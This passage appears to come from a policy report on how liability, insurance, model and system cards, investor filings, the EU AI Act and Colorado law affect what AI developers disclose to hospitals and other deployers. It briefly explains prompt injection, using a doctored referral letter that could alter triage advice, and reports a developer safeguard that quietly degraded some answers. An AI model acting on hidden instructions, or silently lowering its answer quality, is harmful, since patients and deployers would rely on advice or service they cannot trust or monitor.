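Disputes may reveal little to other customers because OpenAI and Anthropic both require arbitration, which is usually private. If a hospital proved to an arbitrator that a model was unsafe for children, it might win $300,000 without a public judgment that would alert other hospitals.

### Insurance for AI errors

The hospital group can pass some of its remaining $1.7 million loss to an insurer. The effect on disclosure depends on whether the insurer considers AI when it sets the premium.

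At present, insurance premiums often do not reflect how safe an AI model is. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) finds that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents lies in "silent coverage", meaning existing policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. The report's lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance, and several co-authors work for insurers or AI developers. If a medical group's malpractice policy covered an AI model's triage errors in this way, the premium would be the same for a safe model and a dangerous one, and the group would have less reason to pay for safety or ask about it.

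Trout and colleagues infer from two surveys that underwriters are underestimating AI risk. In one, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In the other, only one in five businesses reported mature governance of autonomous agents. Underwriters and businesses answered different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

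Insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies. A hospital with such an exclusion has to cover AI-related losses itself, which should make it more demanding when it buys a model. But if it cannot afford those losses, some injured patients may not be compensated.

The report advises insurers to exclude risks that they cannot yet bear, such as failures of upstream model providers. Three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, so one faulty model could produce claims from many policyholders at once. A hospital whose policy has this exclusion could weaken its insurance claim by pursuing the developer. To recover from the developer, the hospital would have to show that the model was at fault, and the developer would hold much of the evidence. Even if the hospital succeeded, the developer would pay only up to the cap. The insurer, which normally has to prove that an exclusion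 applies, could then use the same evidence to refuse the claim.

### What underwriters could ask to see

Specialist policies that explicitly cover AI are still new and inconsistent. Trout and colleagues believe such cover could reach billions of dollars per company by 2030 if insurers cooperate. They doubt insurers can price it from past claims, because the length of tasks that agents can complete has been doubling about every four months. A hospital, for example, would probably replace its triage model before enough patients had made claims over it for an insurer to estimate the risk.

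The report therefore recommends that underwriters examine the system before insuring it. They should ask about the system's safeguards and the organisation's AI knowledge and governance. They should also conduct or require performance tests and red teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail. For some systems they should add chaos testing, which disrupts parts of the system to see how the rest performs. The scores would help set the premium.

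Suppose an insurer covers the hospital group's $1.7 million and charges a premium equal to the expected loss. If tests convince the insurer that a new version of the model makes half as many errors, it can cut the premium by $1.0 million. The group could then pay the developer some of that saving for the improvement. An insurer with fifty hospital customers could also spread the cost of a test that none of them would pay for alone. Insurance could therefore restore the price incentive that disappears when hospitals cannot see quality.

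To price the risk of faults in the model itself, the insurer would need the developer to share its internal test results. The hospital can describe its own safeguards on a questionnaire, but it has no access to those results, and Google's terms could also stop it from letting an insurer benchmark the model through its account. Trout and colleagues suggest partnerships between insurers and model providers, but mainly so that insurers can monitor the controls of policyholders, such as the hospital, and track how they use AI.

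### What happens to findings after an incident

Insurers have another chance to learn about a model when a customer makes a claim. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. The report would explain what failed, and insurers would use it to improve their tests and their advice to customers.

A hospital's lawyers might object to giving an insurer a full report of the hospital's investigation. In US lawsuits, confidential communications with a lawyer are generally privileged, and documents prepared because of expected litigation have some protection from the other side. Sharing the report could put that protection at risk. Lawyers therefore have a reason to direct the investigation themselves and to limit what investigators write down or share. Secrecy may help the hospital if the injured child's family sues,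 but it also keeps the findings from the developer, which could fix the fault, and from other hospitals using the same model.

An insurer can make payment depend on a report, which gives it more influence than a regulator that only invites hospitals to report voluntarily. But a strict requirement could lead hospitals to settle small claims themselves without telling the insurer. Trout and colleagues also propose a shared industry database of incidents, and a voluntary, anonymous reporting scheme at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology modelled on NASA's system for aviation. They cite as a precedent the Closed Claims Project, which pooled medical malpractice records and used them to develop safety practices that helped to reduce deaths sharply. A similar database would help hospitals choose between AI models only if it identified the model and version involved, which it could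 do without naming the hospital.

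## What model cards and system cards tell a deployer

A hospital that can recover little from a developer after an injury depends on what it can learn before it buys. Unless it has the leverage to demand private test results, it has to rely mainly on public documents, and the most detailed are usually the model card and the system card.

### From the model card to the system card

Margaret Mitchell, then at Google, and her colleagues proposed the model card in a 2019 paper. The card was for people deciding whether to use a model they had not built, and it gave test results separately for different groups of people. One of the paper's examples was a card for a model that detected smiles in photographs. A similar card for the triage assistant would give separate error rates for children and adults.

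*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how model cards changed after their inventors moved to Hugging Face. There, the card became a text file stored with each model, written mostly for developers who might download the model. Most cards focus on performance. The sections on bias, risks and limitations are optional, and many developers write little in them.

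System cards are longer reports that developers of large general-purpose models publish at release. OpenAI issued one with GPT-4 in 2023. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 opens with the model's advances in coding, knowledge work and problem-solving, then explains why Anthropic sells it in two forms. Fable, the form on general sale, has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. A report like this is written as much for regulators, safety researchers and the public as for customers, and none of it is specifically for hospitals.

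### What a liable hospital needs to know

A hospital group that pays for the triage assistant's errors would want six things from the developer:

1. Error rates for triage, with separate figures for children, adults and other groups it treats.
2. The ways in which the model is known to fail, such as underrating certain symptoms.
3. How the model behaves under the hospital's own instructions and settings.
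4. Notice before the model changes, with an account of what will be different.
5. Reports of incidents at other customers.
6. Advice on monitoring, including how many consultations to check and what result should lead the hospital to stop using the model.

The developer can't supply all of this, because it has not seen the hospital's instructions and learns of incidents only if customers report them. The hospital or its application vendor would have to do some of the testing.

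### What developers disclose in general

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scores 13 developers on 100 indicators, giving one point for each kind of information disclosed. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use after release. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six. Two people scored each indicator independently, agreeing 89% of the time, and every company could dispute its score.

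The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Some of the fall probably comes from changes to the index, since 55 of the indicators were new and only nine stayed the same. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

Companies did best on the indicators about use after release, earning about half of the available points, mostly for policies and advice. All 13 companies published lists of permitted and prohibited uses, but none gave detailed statistics on how much customers used its main model. Without such figures, a hospital that hears of 30 serious errors elsewhere can't tell whether they happened in 10,000 uses or 10 million.

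Twelve companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Only IBM published enough for outsiders to repeat its risk tests. Deployer liability would produce this pattern of many forbidden uses and few published failure rates, but a limited budget would too, because writing a policy costs less than running a test.

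The four developers that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on the model's risks. Deployer liability should have this effect if buyers distrust developers that don't disclose. The evidence is thin, however. Amazon, one of the four, scored only 39. All four wrote their own reports for the index, compared with only three of the other nine companies, and companies that did so scored considerably higher. The gap was widest for data and computing power, which matter more to a customer worried about copyright than to one worried about harm to patients.

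### Three developers checked against the list

The table shows how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored in the parts of the index most relevant to the hospital's needs. The scores are for Claude 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, which newer models have since replaced.

| What the hospital wants to know | Closest part of the index | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates and ways of failing | Risks | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
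| Whether the safeguards work | Model mitigations | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| When the model will change | Release | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| What has gone wrong elsewhere | Post-deployment monitoring | 4 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| How to use the model safely | Downstream mitigations | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

None of the 100 indicators requires a developer to publish an error rate for a particular profession, so a developer could get a perfect score without giving the hospital the number it most wants, the error rate for triage. Even IBM, which scored 95, didn't have to publish anything about triage.

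Newer documents have the same gap. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, for a model released in November 2026, compares the model with rivals on coding, business workflows, protein design, robotics and other tasks, none of them clinical. Separate results for different groups of people are also hard to find. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers of the most advanced models rarely report results on responsible AI benchmarks, and that the standardised data needed to track fairness over time does not exist.

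Developers disclose more about how their models fail. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Norwegian research institute Simula compared Anthropic's card for the two models with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula notes that Anthropic reported two declines that could affect triage. The new model was worse at handling the risk of self-harm, which could harm a suicidal patient. It was also worse at resisting prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text to change what the model does, so a doctored referral letter could alter its advice. Simula found comparable declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. It criticised Anthropic for placing the bad results beneath a reassuring headline, where a hospital manager who read only the summary could miss them.

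The hospital will learn little from a card about how the model behaves under the hospital's instructions. Simula found that several of Anthropic's best results depended on internal test software, large computing budgets or settings that customers cannot get through the public API, and that such practices are common among leading developers. Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5.2 with its rivals mostly uses each model's highest effort setting, at which the model does the most work on each answer. Those scores would not show how the model performs at a faster, cheaper setting that the hospital might choose.

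Some patients might get their advice from a model other than Fable 5.2. When Anthropic's biology safeguards flag a question to Fable 5.2, Anthropic normally passes it to the less capable Claude Opus 5, though API customers have to configure this themselves. If the safeguards flagged some patients' questions, the hospital would need each model's error rate and the share of questions it answered.

Companies vary in how well they tell deployers about changes. Every company in the index published a change log, but Wan and colleagues name six companies without a published system for numbering and retiring versions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are not among the six. Anthropic also corrects its cards openly. Two days after releasing Fable 5, it added a list of corrections to the model's *System Card* (2026), including one to the effort level at which the model had done best on one benchmark.

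But Anthropic built a safeguard into Fable 5 that could weaken answers about advanced AI development without telling the user. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the company's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers objected. A triage assistant would probably never have triggered the safeguard, but a hospital can't monitor quality properly if a supplier may secretly lower it. Some changes come without warning even to the developer. Soon after Fable 5's release, a US export-control order led Anthropic to shut the model down for every customer, and access returned later.

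The index has two indicators on incidents, one for security breaches and one for misuse. A hospital wouldn't learn from either that the model had given bad advice to patients elsewhere. A card published on the day of release can't include later incidents, so the developer would have to update it or issue separate notices.

All three developers earned full marks on the last item, monitoring, for their advice to customers. But much of the index score for this item is for protection against deliberate attacks. To decide how many ordinary consultations to check, the hospital needs to know roughly how many errors to expect, and it doesn't have that figure.

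### Why a long report can leave these questions open

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews Anthropic's November 2026 system card, whose topics include biological threats, dangerous autonomy, cyberattacks, influence campaigns, prompt injection and the model's welfare. Most of these bear on whether Anthropic can safely release the model to everyone. To decide that, a developer has to consider the worst thing any user might do with the model. A hospital needs to know how often the model makes ordinary mistakes with honest patients, because a nurse can't judge its advice on a child's fever from knowing that it almost always refuses to help make a pathogen.

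Safeguards against catastrophe can also make a model less useful to a hospital. Anthropic had to adjust Fable 5's biology safeguards because they were flagging harmless questions. A medical user would want to know how often they still flag such questions.

One card also has to serve every customer, including banks and employers, so listing error rates for every use would make it enormous. The application vendor could write a card about triage, and a US rule on health software used to require something similar. But the vendor would still need the developer to tell it about faults in the underlying model.

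### Cards for models that anyone can download

A hospital could instead run, on its own computers, an open-weight model, which is one whose weights anyone can download. It could then keep the same version as long as it liked and test it freely. But it might have no supplier to question, so it would depend more on the card.

Chae and colleagues studied the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and searched their cards for terms related to the risks on a US government list. Almost all the models had a card, and 75% of the 500 had some safety-related content, but only 21% had an acceptable use policy. Terms about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers appeared in 256 cards, while terms about harmful bias appeared in only 183.

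A keyword search counts a one-line disclaimer the same as a careful test report, so these figures probably overstate how much the cards disclose. The researchers found that many safety sections contained only general warnings, such as "may generate harmful content", and didn't describe what the developer had tested. Many cards also omitted the fact that a model had been trained on another model's outputs, so a hospital using such a model could not tell whether it had inherited a known fault.

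More popular models did not have better documentation. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance terms a card contained, while the identity of the developer mattered much more. This suggests that demand alone does not produce fuller cards. However, most downloads may come from people who are only experimenting, so the result is weak evidence of what a hospital facing liability could get by asking.

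Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" that would describe a model's origins, the systems that influenced its training and its observed behaviour under realistic misuse. They would also write the usage policy into the licence to make it easier to enforce. Test scores would be optional, so the hospital might learn where a model's faults came from without learning how often it misjudges children.

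The paper considers the objection that mandatory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often cost a lot and inform few people. It responds that readers of model cards have more expertise than ordinary consumers. That is true of a hospital group with its own engineers, but a rural clinic may be closer to an ordinary consumer in expertise. The paper also accepts that developers may choose flattering facts about their own models, and it recommends outside audits.

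Some developers use cards to assign responsibility. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched more than four million Hugging Face cards, along with discussions and records of changes, for references to the EU's AI Act and found only about 1,500. Statements about compliance mostly dealt with who was responsible, and sometimes passed the duty to users. They seldom dealt with how the developer had complied. Developers who cite a law are likely to write about responsibility, so these cards may not be typical.

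### What companies tell their investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be liable for misleading statements. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) used their SEC filings to check whether companies had disclosed a type of AI risk before it caused harm.

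The researchers collected 9,001 AI incidents recorded since 2016 and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had supplied or used the systems involved. They used AI models to sort the incidents and the risks disclosed in the filings into the same 24 types, and the models' classifications closely matched a human's on samples of 100. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare filings from before and after the incident.

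| | Risk type disclosed before | Not disclosed before |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed afterwards | 845 | 99 |
| Not disclosed afterwards | 7 | 950 |

In half of the cases, the company never disclosed that type of risk. For example, in November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, and its parent company, Alphabet, did not disclose that type of risk in its filings before or after. By contrast, when Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die that same month, Alphabet had already warned investors about that type of harm.

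Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, the category that would include most triage errors, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues argue that companies disclose a harm in their filings when someone can make them pay for it. They inferred this from the pattern of disclosure, because they could not observe what incidents cost the companies. The share of incidents whose risk type a company never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

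Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk beforehand in 58% of incidents involving systems they had provided, but in only 24% of incidents involving systems they had only deployed. Tesla may account for part of this difference, because it had disclosed the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents and the study does not count private drivers as deployers.

These disclosures rarely contained details that a hospital could use. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led a company to revise its warning to mention the technology, product or harm involved, and companies themselves reported only 33 of the incidents. Even a vague warning counted as a match if it concerned the same type of risk.

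Companies have responded to disclosure rules with general warnings before. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research that found companies' cybersecurity warnings were once associated with later breaches. That link weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to disclose such risks regardless of how exposed they were.

The study covers filings for investors, not model cards, and it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was registered with the SEC. It suggests that the threat of liability for misleading investors can lead companies to mention a risk without reporting a measured rate of how often it occurs.

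### Possible reasons for the gaps

Wan and colleagues suggest that developers report less about risks than about abilities because reporting risks could expose them to lawsuits. This is plausible, but they did not test it. IBM, Writer and OpenAI are all American companies facing much the same liability law, yet they scored 95, 72 and 35, so liability law alone can't explain such large differences. A developer may also hide a bad error rate to protect the price it charges.

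Trade secrecy better explains why developers disclose little about how they build their models. Companies earned only 15% of the points for describing the properties of their training data and 26% for computing power. Disclosing either could help a competitor, and details of the data could also help a copyright owner sue. An error rate for children would reveal little about how to copy the model, though it might help a competitor's sales staff.

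Fear of misuse explains even less of the information the hospital is missing, since an attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a model underestimates how serious a fever is. System cards also devote much of their space to biology and cybersecurity, the areas where published details would be most dangerous.

In the triage example, a developer would need to review about 11,000 consultations with children and 11,000 with adults to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between them. At $30 per expert review, that would cost $660,000. Split among fifty hospital groups, the cost would be $13,200 each, and each group would save $300,000 a year by knowing the result. Cost is therefore a weak reason for a developer that sells widely to hospitals not to run the test. It matters more when a model has many uses, since testing 200 such uses would cost $132 million.

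The developer also can't test for uses it hasn't thought of. Anthropic's benchmarks for Fable 5.2 largely follow the uses it advertises, such as coding and scientific research. Unforeseen use is a much weaker explanation for gaps in testing when a developer sells a product for a particular field, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT for Healthcare.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Developers' internal test records would be the most useful evidence, and courts can sometimes order a company to produce them. If the records contained an error rate for children that the card left out, neither cost nor lack of foresight could explain the omission. If the developer never ran the test, researchers would still need to find out why, because fear of lawsuits can discourage testing as well as publication.

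Hospitals could learn something about why a developer withholds error rates by asking for them in confidence. A developer worried about competitors or attackers should be more willing to share them with a customer that promises secrecy. That promise would do less to reassure a developer worried about lawsuits, since a court could order the hospital to hand over the figures. Hospitals could also offer to pay for the test and supply the patient records, which would rule out cost as a reason to refuse.

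Researchers could compare what a developer publishes about its general-purpose model with what it publishes about its health product. If error rates were missing from both, difficulty in foreseeing how the model will be used would be an unlikely reason, because the health product has a known use.

The most direct way to test whether liability affects disclosure would be to study a change in the law. Comparing countries would be difficult because developers usually publish one card for the whole world. Researchers could instead study a law that prevented published error rates from being used against developers, but only in medical cases. If developers then published more error rates for medical uses but not for lending or hiring, fear of lawsuits was probably part of the reason they hadn't published the medical rates before.

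## Laws that require developers to inform deployers

A hospital may be unable to find a model's error rate in public documents and may lack the bargaining power to demand it, but legislation could require the developer to disclose it. The EU's AI Act and a Colorado act that takes effect on 1 January 2027 both require AI suppliers to tell business customers about their products' limits. However, the EU rule most likely to get the hospital group an error rate for children won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and Colorado's disclosure rules exempt most health care.

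### What the developer owes the vendor

Under the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must inform the application vendor. The vendor must then inform the deployer if the finished product is "high-risk", a category that includes systems for hiring, credit scoring and emergency patient triage.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires a model's developer to make documentation available to any firm that intends to build the model into an AI system, so a vendor can ask for it before choosing a model. The documentation must give the vendor a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable the vendor to meet its own duties under the Act, though the developer may protect trade secrets. A hospital that builds its own assistant on the developer's API also has a right to these documents, because the Act then treats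 it as the system's provider, but a hospital that buys a finished triage product does not.

The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information vendors must receive. The European Parliament and Council's *Annex XI* (2024) lists what developers must have ready for the EU's AI Office and national regulators.

| Information | Vendors (Annex XII) | Regulators (Annex XI) |
|---|---|---|
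| Intended tasks, usage policy, release date, licence | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Format of inputs and outputs | Yes, with their maximum size | Yes |
| How to build the model into a product | Yes, with relevant software versions | Yes |
| Training data | Type, origin and how the developer curated it | Also the amount, how the developer selected it, and checks for bias |
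| Training methods and reasons for design choices | No | Yes |
| Computing power and energy used | No | Yes |
| Test results | No | Yes, in more detail for the most capable models |

A hospital has little use for data on a model's energy consumption, but it would want the bias checks and test results. Regulators can ask for those checks and results, and Article 53 requires them to keep what they receive confidential.

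Annex XII is only a minimum, so a vendor could argue for more, on the grounds that it can hardly have a good understanding of a model's limitations if the developer knows that the model misjudges children and doesn't say so. The developer could reply that the Act lists test results only among the documents for regulators, and that its own results are confidential. Even if the vendor won, the developer might have no triage results to share, because neither annex requires it to test its model on triage.

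The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025, gives developers a standard form for this documentation. Developers may sign the code or show in another way that they comply with the law. Signatories also agree to answer vendors' requests for further information needed to understand the model, normally within 14 days. The triage vendor could use this commitment to ask for the model's error rate for children, but the developer might claim confidentiality or reply that it has never measured that rate.

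Developers that publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence don't have to prepare either set of documents, unless the model is one of the most capable, which the Act regards as posing "systemic risk". A vendor that uses an exempt model has to rely on the model card and its own tests.

### What the vendor owes the deployer

Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the vendor, to give deployers instructions for use. These must state the system's purpose, expected accuracy, foreseeable risks and required human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also report the system's performance for particular groups of people. For the triage assistant, this could mean separate error rates for children and adults. A vendor would find it hard to argue that a sixfold difference was not worth reporting, but it would first have to measure the difference or learn of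 it from the developer.

Under Article 25, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a deployer can also become the provider and take on these duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes a system that was not high-risk for a high-risk use. For example, a hospital that set up a general-purpose chatbot to triage emergency patients would become the provider and would have to write the instructions itself instead of receiving them.

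The firm that first supplied the system must cooperate with the new provider. Under a July 2026 amendment, this includes providing technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. If the firm had measured the system's error rate for children, it would probably have to disclose it as a known limitation. But the firm does not have to do any of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Google's ban on clinical use would probably meet that condition, but OpenAI's more ambiguous terms might not.

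Article 25 has a separate rule for a vendor that builds a high-risk system with another company's model. The vendor and the model's developer must agree in writing what information, technical access and help the vendor needs to comply fully with the Act. This applies even to open-source general-purpose models, although a vendor that downloads one may struggle to find anyone to sign the agreement. The rule does not oblige a developer to accept a customer whose demands it dislikes.

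In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) warns that developers may refuse to supply high-risk systems if the duty is too broad or uncertain. Schnurr proposes that developers answer only requests tied to a specific legal duty, and that vendors be entitled to ask for more when the model has more influence on the system's risks. The triage vendor would have a strong case for asking for more, because the model produces the advice. The paper comes from a series by the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, that received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

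Schnurr also suggests that developers could share sensitive performance data under a confidentiality agreement, and send the most sensitive material to a regulator or trusted third party instead of the vendor. An outside review might reassure the vendor that the developer manages risks properly, but it would not help a nurse decide which patients' advice to check.

Many supply chains have another firm between the model's developer and the vendor. A vendor that builds on Microsoft's Copilot, for example, relies on OpenAI's models but may have no contract with OpenAI. Schnurr would make each firm responsible for obtaining information from its own supplier. This is easier than requiring a vendor to track down every company involved, but details could be lost as information passes between firms. For instance, a developer might measure the error rate for children, while the hospital is told only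 that "performance may vary".

### Which EU duties apply now

The Act already requires developers to inform vendors, but it doesn't yet require vendors to inform deployers. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) gives the dates for general-purpose models. VdA, a Portuguese law firm, gives the new dates for high-risk systems.

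| Duty | Date |
|---|---|
| Developers document new general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Developers document models already on the market by August 2025 | By 2 August 2027 |
| Vendors and suppliers meet the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems | From 2 December 2027 |
| Vendors and suppliers meet the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |

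Without the delay, the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems, including those for hiring and credit, would have started in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, explains that technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late, which made the rules more burdensome than expected. The delay affects both Article 13 and Article 25. When the rules apply to the triage assistant depends on whether it counts as a medical device.

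### Can a vendor prove that it complies?

The delay also postpones a problem described in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026). The researchers worked with software developers and compliance staff at Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank. They considered a hiring system that uses another company's model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist, leaving the final choice to a person. They turned the Act's requirements for such a system into 94 checklist items and 488 questions that its vendor should be able to answer.

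A vendor can answer some of these questions by experiment. To learn which parts of a CV influence the score, for example, it can remove one part at a time and see how the score changes. If the model is open, the vendor can also examine the calculations inside. But a vendor using a closed model depends on the developer to explain how the model was trained and what might change in the next version.

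Punzi and colleagues conclude that the documents vendors receive may not give them enough evidence to show that they comply, though the law makes them responsible for doing so. They describe Annex XII as a strict subset of Annex XI, which is nearly right, though Annex XII adds a few practical details. They also find that the Code of Practice form does little to close the gap. The Act encourages the AI Office to publish model contract terms, which might help, but the Office had not done so when they wrote.

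This conclusion comes from comparing legal texts. The comparison shows that the law doesn't guarantee vendors the evidence they need, though some may still obtain it by contract or produce it themselves. The study reports no case of a vendor being refused information it requested, and the checklist has not yet been tested with users.

In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) are more optimistic than the recruitment study. They argue that the Act does not expect a firm to document training data it never controlled. The firm can rely on the public summary of training content that Article 53 requires from the developer, and document only what it adds, such as its own training data and reference documents. Their software runs 43 automatic checks on an AI system. In trials on two business systems, it found everything that a manual audit had found, with about 75% less labour.

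Their argument works better for training data than for errors. A summary of training content doesn't show how often a model is wrong, and the software checks only that a machine-readable summary exists. Even that check might have failed at first, because Blankvoort and colleagues searched exhaustively and found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. More may have appeared since enforcement began in August.

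Paul and Nandy also propose a test for bias that the vendor can run without the developer's help. The vendor submits the same request several times, changing only a personal characteristic, and compares the answers. This works well for hiring, because an applicant's score shouldn't change with the name on the CV. It works less well for triage, where different advice may be correct because a fever can be more urgent in a baby than in an adult. The vendor would still need doctors to judge the answers.

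### What Colorado deployers will receive

Colorado requires suppliers to inform deployers directly. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which the governor signed on 14 May, applies to technology that materially influences decisions about jobs, education, housing, loans, insurance, health care or essential public services. Its definition of "developer" includes application vendors and the makers of components intended or marketed for such technology. A company that trains a general-purpose model is not a developer under the act if someone builds the model into a hiring tool without the company's actual knowledge.

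The act does little for the triage assistant. Hospitals subject to federal health privacy law are exempt from its disclosure rules except for employment decisions, and so are the firms that serve them. Medical devices under the Food and Drug Administration's oversight are exempt too. But the hospital group is also an employer. Suppose it uses a vendor's product to score job applications in Colorado. From January 2027 the vendor must give it:

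1. A general statement of the product's intended uses and any known harmful or inappropriate uses.
2. The categories of data used to train it, as far as the vendor knows them.
3. Its known limitations, including known risks and circumstances in which nobody should use it.
4. Instructions for use, monitoring and human review.
5. The information the group needs for its own notices to applicants.

The group must send a rejected applicant an explanation within 30 days if the product materially influenced the decision. The explanation must describe the product's role and how to request more information, such as the product's version number and the sources of personal data. The group must provide only those additional details that the vendor has supplied.

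None of the five items requires an error rate. A vendor that has never compared the product's scores for older and younger applicants has no known limitation to report, so the act gives it no reason to run the comparison. If the vendor has found a difference, it must disclose it, but it might try to satisfy the act by saying only that results can vary by age.

The rule on updates is stronger. The vendor must notify each deployer "within a reasonable time" of any change that it knows, or should know, is likely to materially affect the product's performance. This includes changes to the model's parameters and default settings. The vendor can publish the details in release notes if it tells each deployer about the notes. A deployer would know when to test again, instead of waiting months for a pattern to appear in its records. But the vendor need not state how much performance has changed, and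 it may send the notice after making the change.

The vendor can withhold trade secrets but must tell the group when it withholds information. Being told this would give the group reason to distrust the vendor's silence. But the requirement appears in the provision on information for applicants' notices, so it may not apply to an undisclosed limitation.

Only the state attorney general can enforce these duties, so the hospital group cannot sue under the act for the missing documents. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, a firm generally has 60 days to correct a violation if the attorney general thinks correction is possible, but firms that break the rules knowingly or repeatedly have no right to this period. A vendor that forgot to send a document would therefore risk little, while one that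 deliberately hid a bias could face a penalty at once.

### How Colorado divides the cost of discrimination

The act creates no new right to sue, but it requires courts hearing lawsuits under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws to divide fault between developers and deployers according to each one's share of the blame. Existing law still determines whether an applicant can collect the full amount awarded from one defendant.

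Suppose older applicants win $1 million because the product gave lower scores to applicants with long careers. The court puts 60% of the fault on the vendor, which knew about the problem, and 40% on the hospital group, which reviewed none of the rejections. The vendor's share is $600,000 and the group's is $400,000.

The vendor's contract may require the group to cover any claim arising from the group's use of the product. Colorado voids such a clause where it would protect a firm from paying for its own discriminatory conduct, so the vendor could not recover its $600,000 from the group.

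The ban also stops the vendor from promising to pay the group's $400,000. Such a promise might have shown confidence in the product, as a warranty can, but it would also have reduced the group's reason to review rejections. Both firms may still buy insurance. The act has no provision on liability caps, so a court may have to decide whether a cap that stops the group from recovering the vendor's share amounts to an indemnity.

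### Does the act reward narrow statements of intended use?

The vendor owes nothing if the group used the product in a way that the vendor did not intend, document, market, advertise, configure or contract for. The group might then owe the full $1.0 million. This protection is fair if the group used an applicant-scoring product to choose which nurses to dismiss. But the vendor writes the statement of intended use and has an incentive to make it narrow.

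Suppose the vendor states that the product should be used only if a person reviews every rejection. The vendor earns $100,000 a year from each customer before damages, and each customer has a 5% chance a year of losing a case like this one. Without the condition, the vendor expects to pay $30,000 a year in damages per customer. If customers ignore the condition and courts treat that as unintended use, the vendor pays nothing. The condition is profitable unless it drives away more than 30% of customers.

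A narrow statement also reduces what the vendor has to disclose, because it must supply documents only for consequential decisions for which it marketed, configured or sold the product. The statement can also keep an indemnity valid, because the ban on indemnities doesn't protect the group if the use was unintended and the vendor supplied the required documents.

The wording of the act limits the advantage. Marketing counts as well as documentation, so a vendor that advertises automatic rejection can't escape liability just by forbidding that use in the manual. It must also stop advertising it. Because the indemnity depends on the documents, the vendor also has a reason to supply them. But its basic protection from liability doesn't depend on supplying them. No court has yet decided how far a customer must depart from the instructions before its use becomes unintended.

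Narrow statements can be useful to deployers. "Do not use for applicants with more than 25 years' experience, whom the product ranked too low in our tests" would tell a deployer which applicants it might be treating unfairly. "Not intended as the sole basis for employment decisions" would give the vendor a similar defence without revealing a fault. The act requires the vendor to disclose the ranking problem if it knows about it, but the general statement is safer for a vendor that hasn't looked for such problems.

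The EU's exemption for suppliers that rule out high-risk use creates a similar incentive. Schnurr proposes letting suppliers of models and other components rule out such use too, but would not protect a supplier already under contract for a high-risk system if it knew of that use and accepted it. Colorado's law is more lenient because a vendor that learns of an unintended use does not have to give the customer documents for that use.

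### The 2024 act and the court challenge

The 2026 act replaces Senate Bill 24-205, which Colorado passed in 2024 but repealed before it took effect. According to Davis Polk and Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act*, the earlier act would have required more of developers. Holland & Knight (2026) note that it had no rules on dividing liability or on indemnities.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
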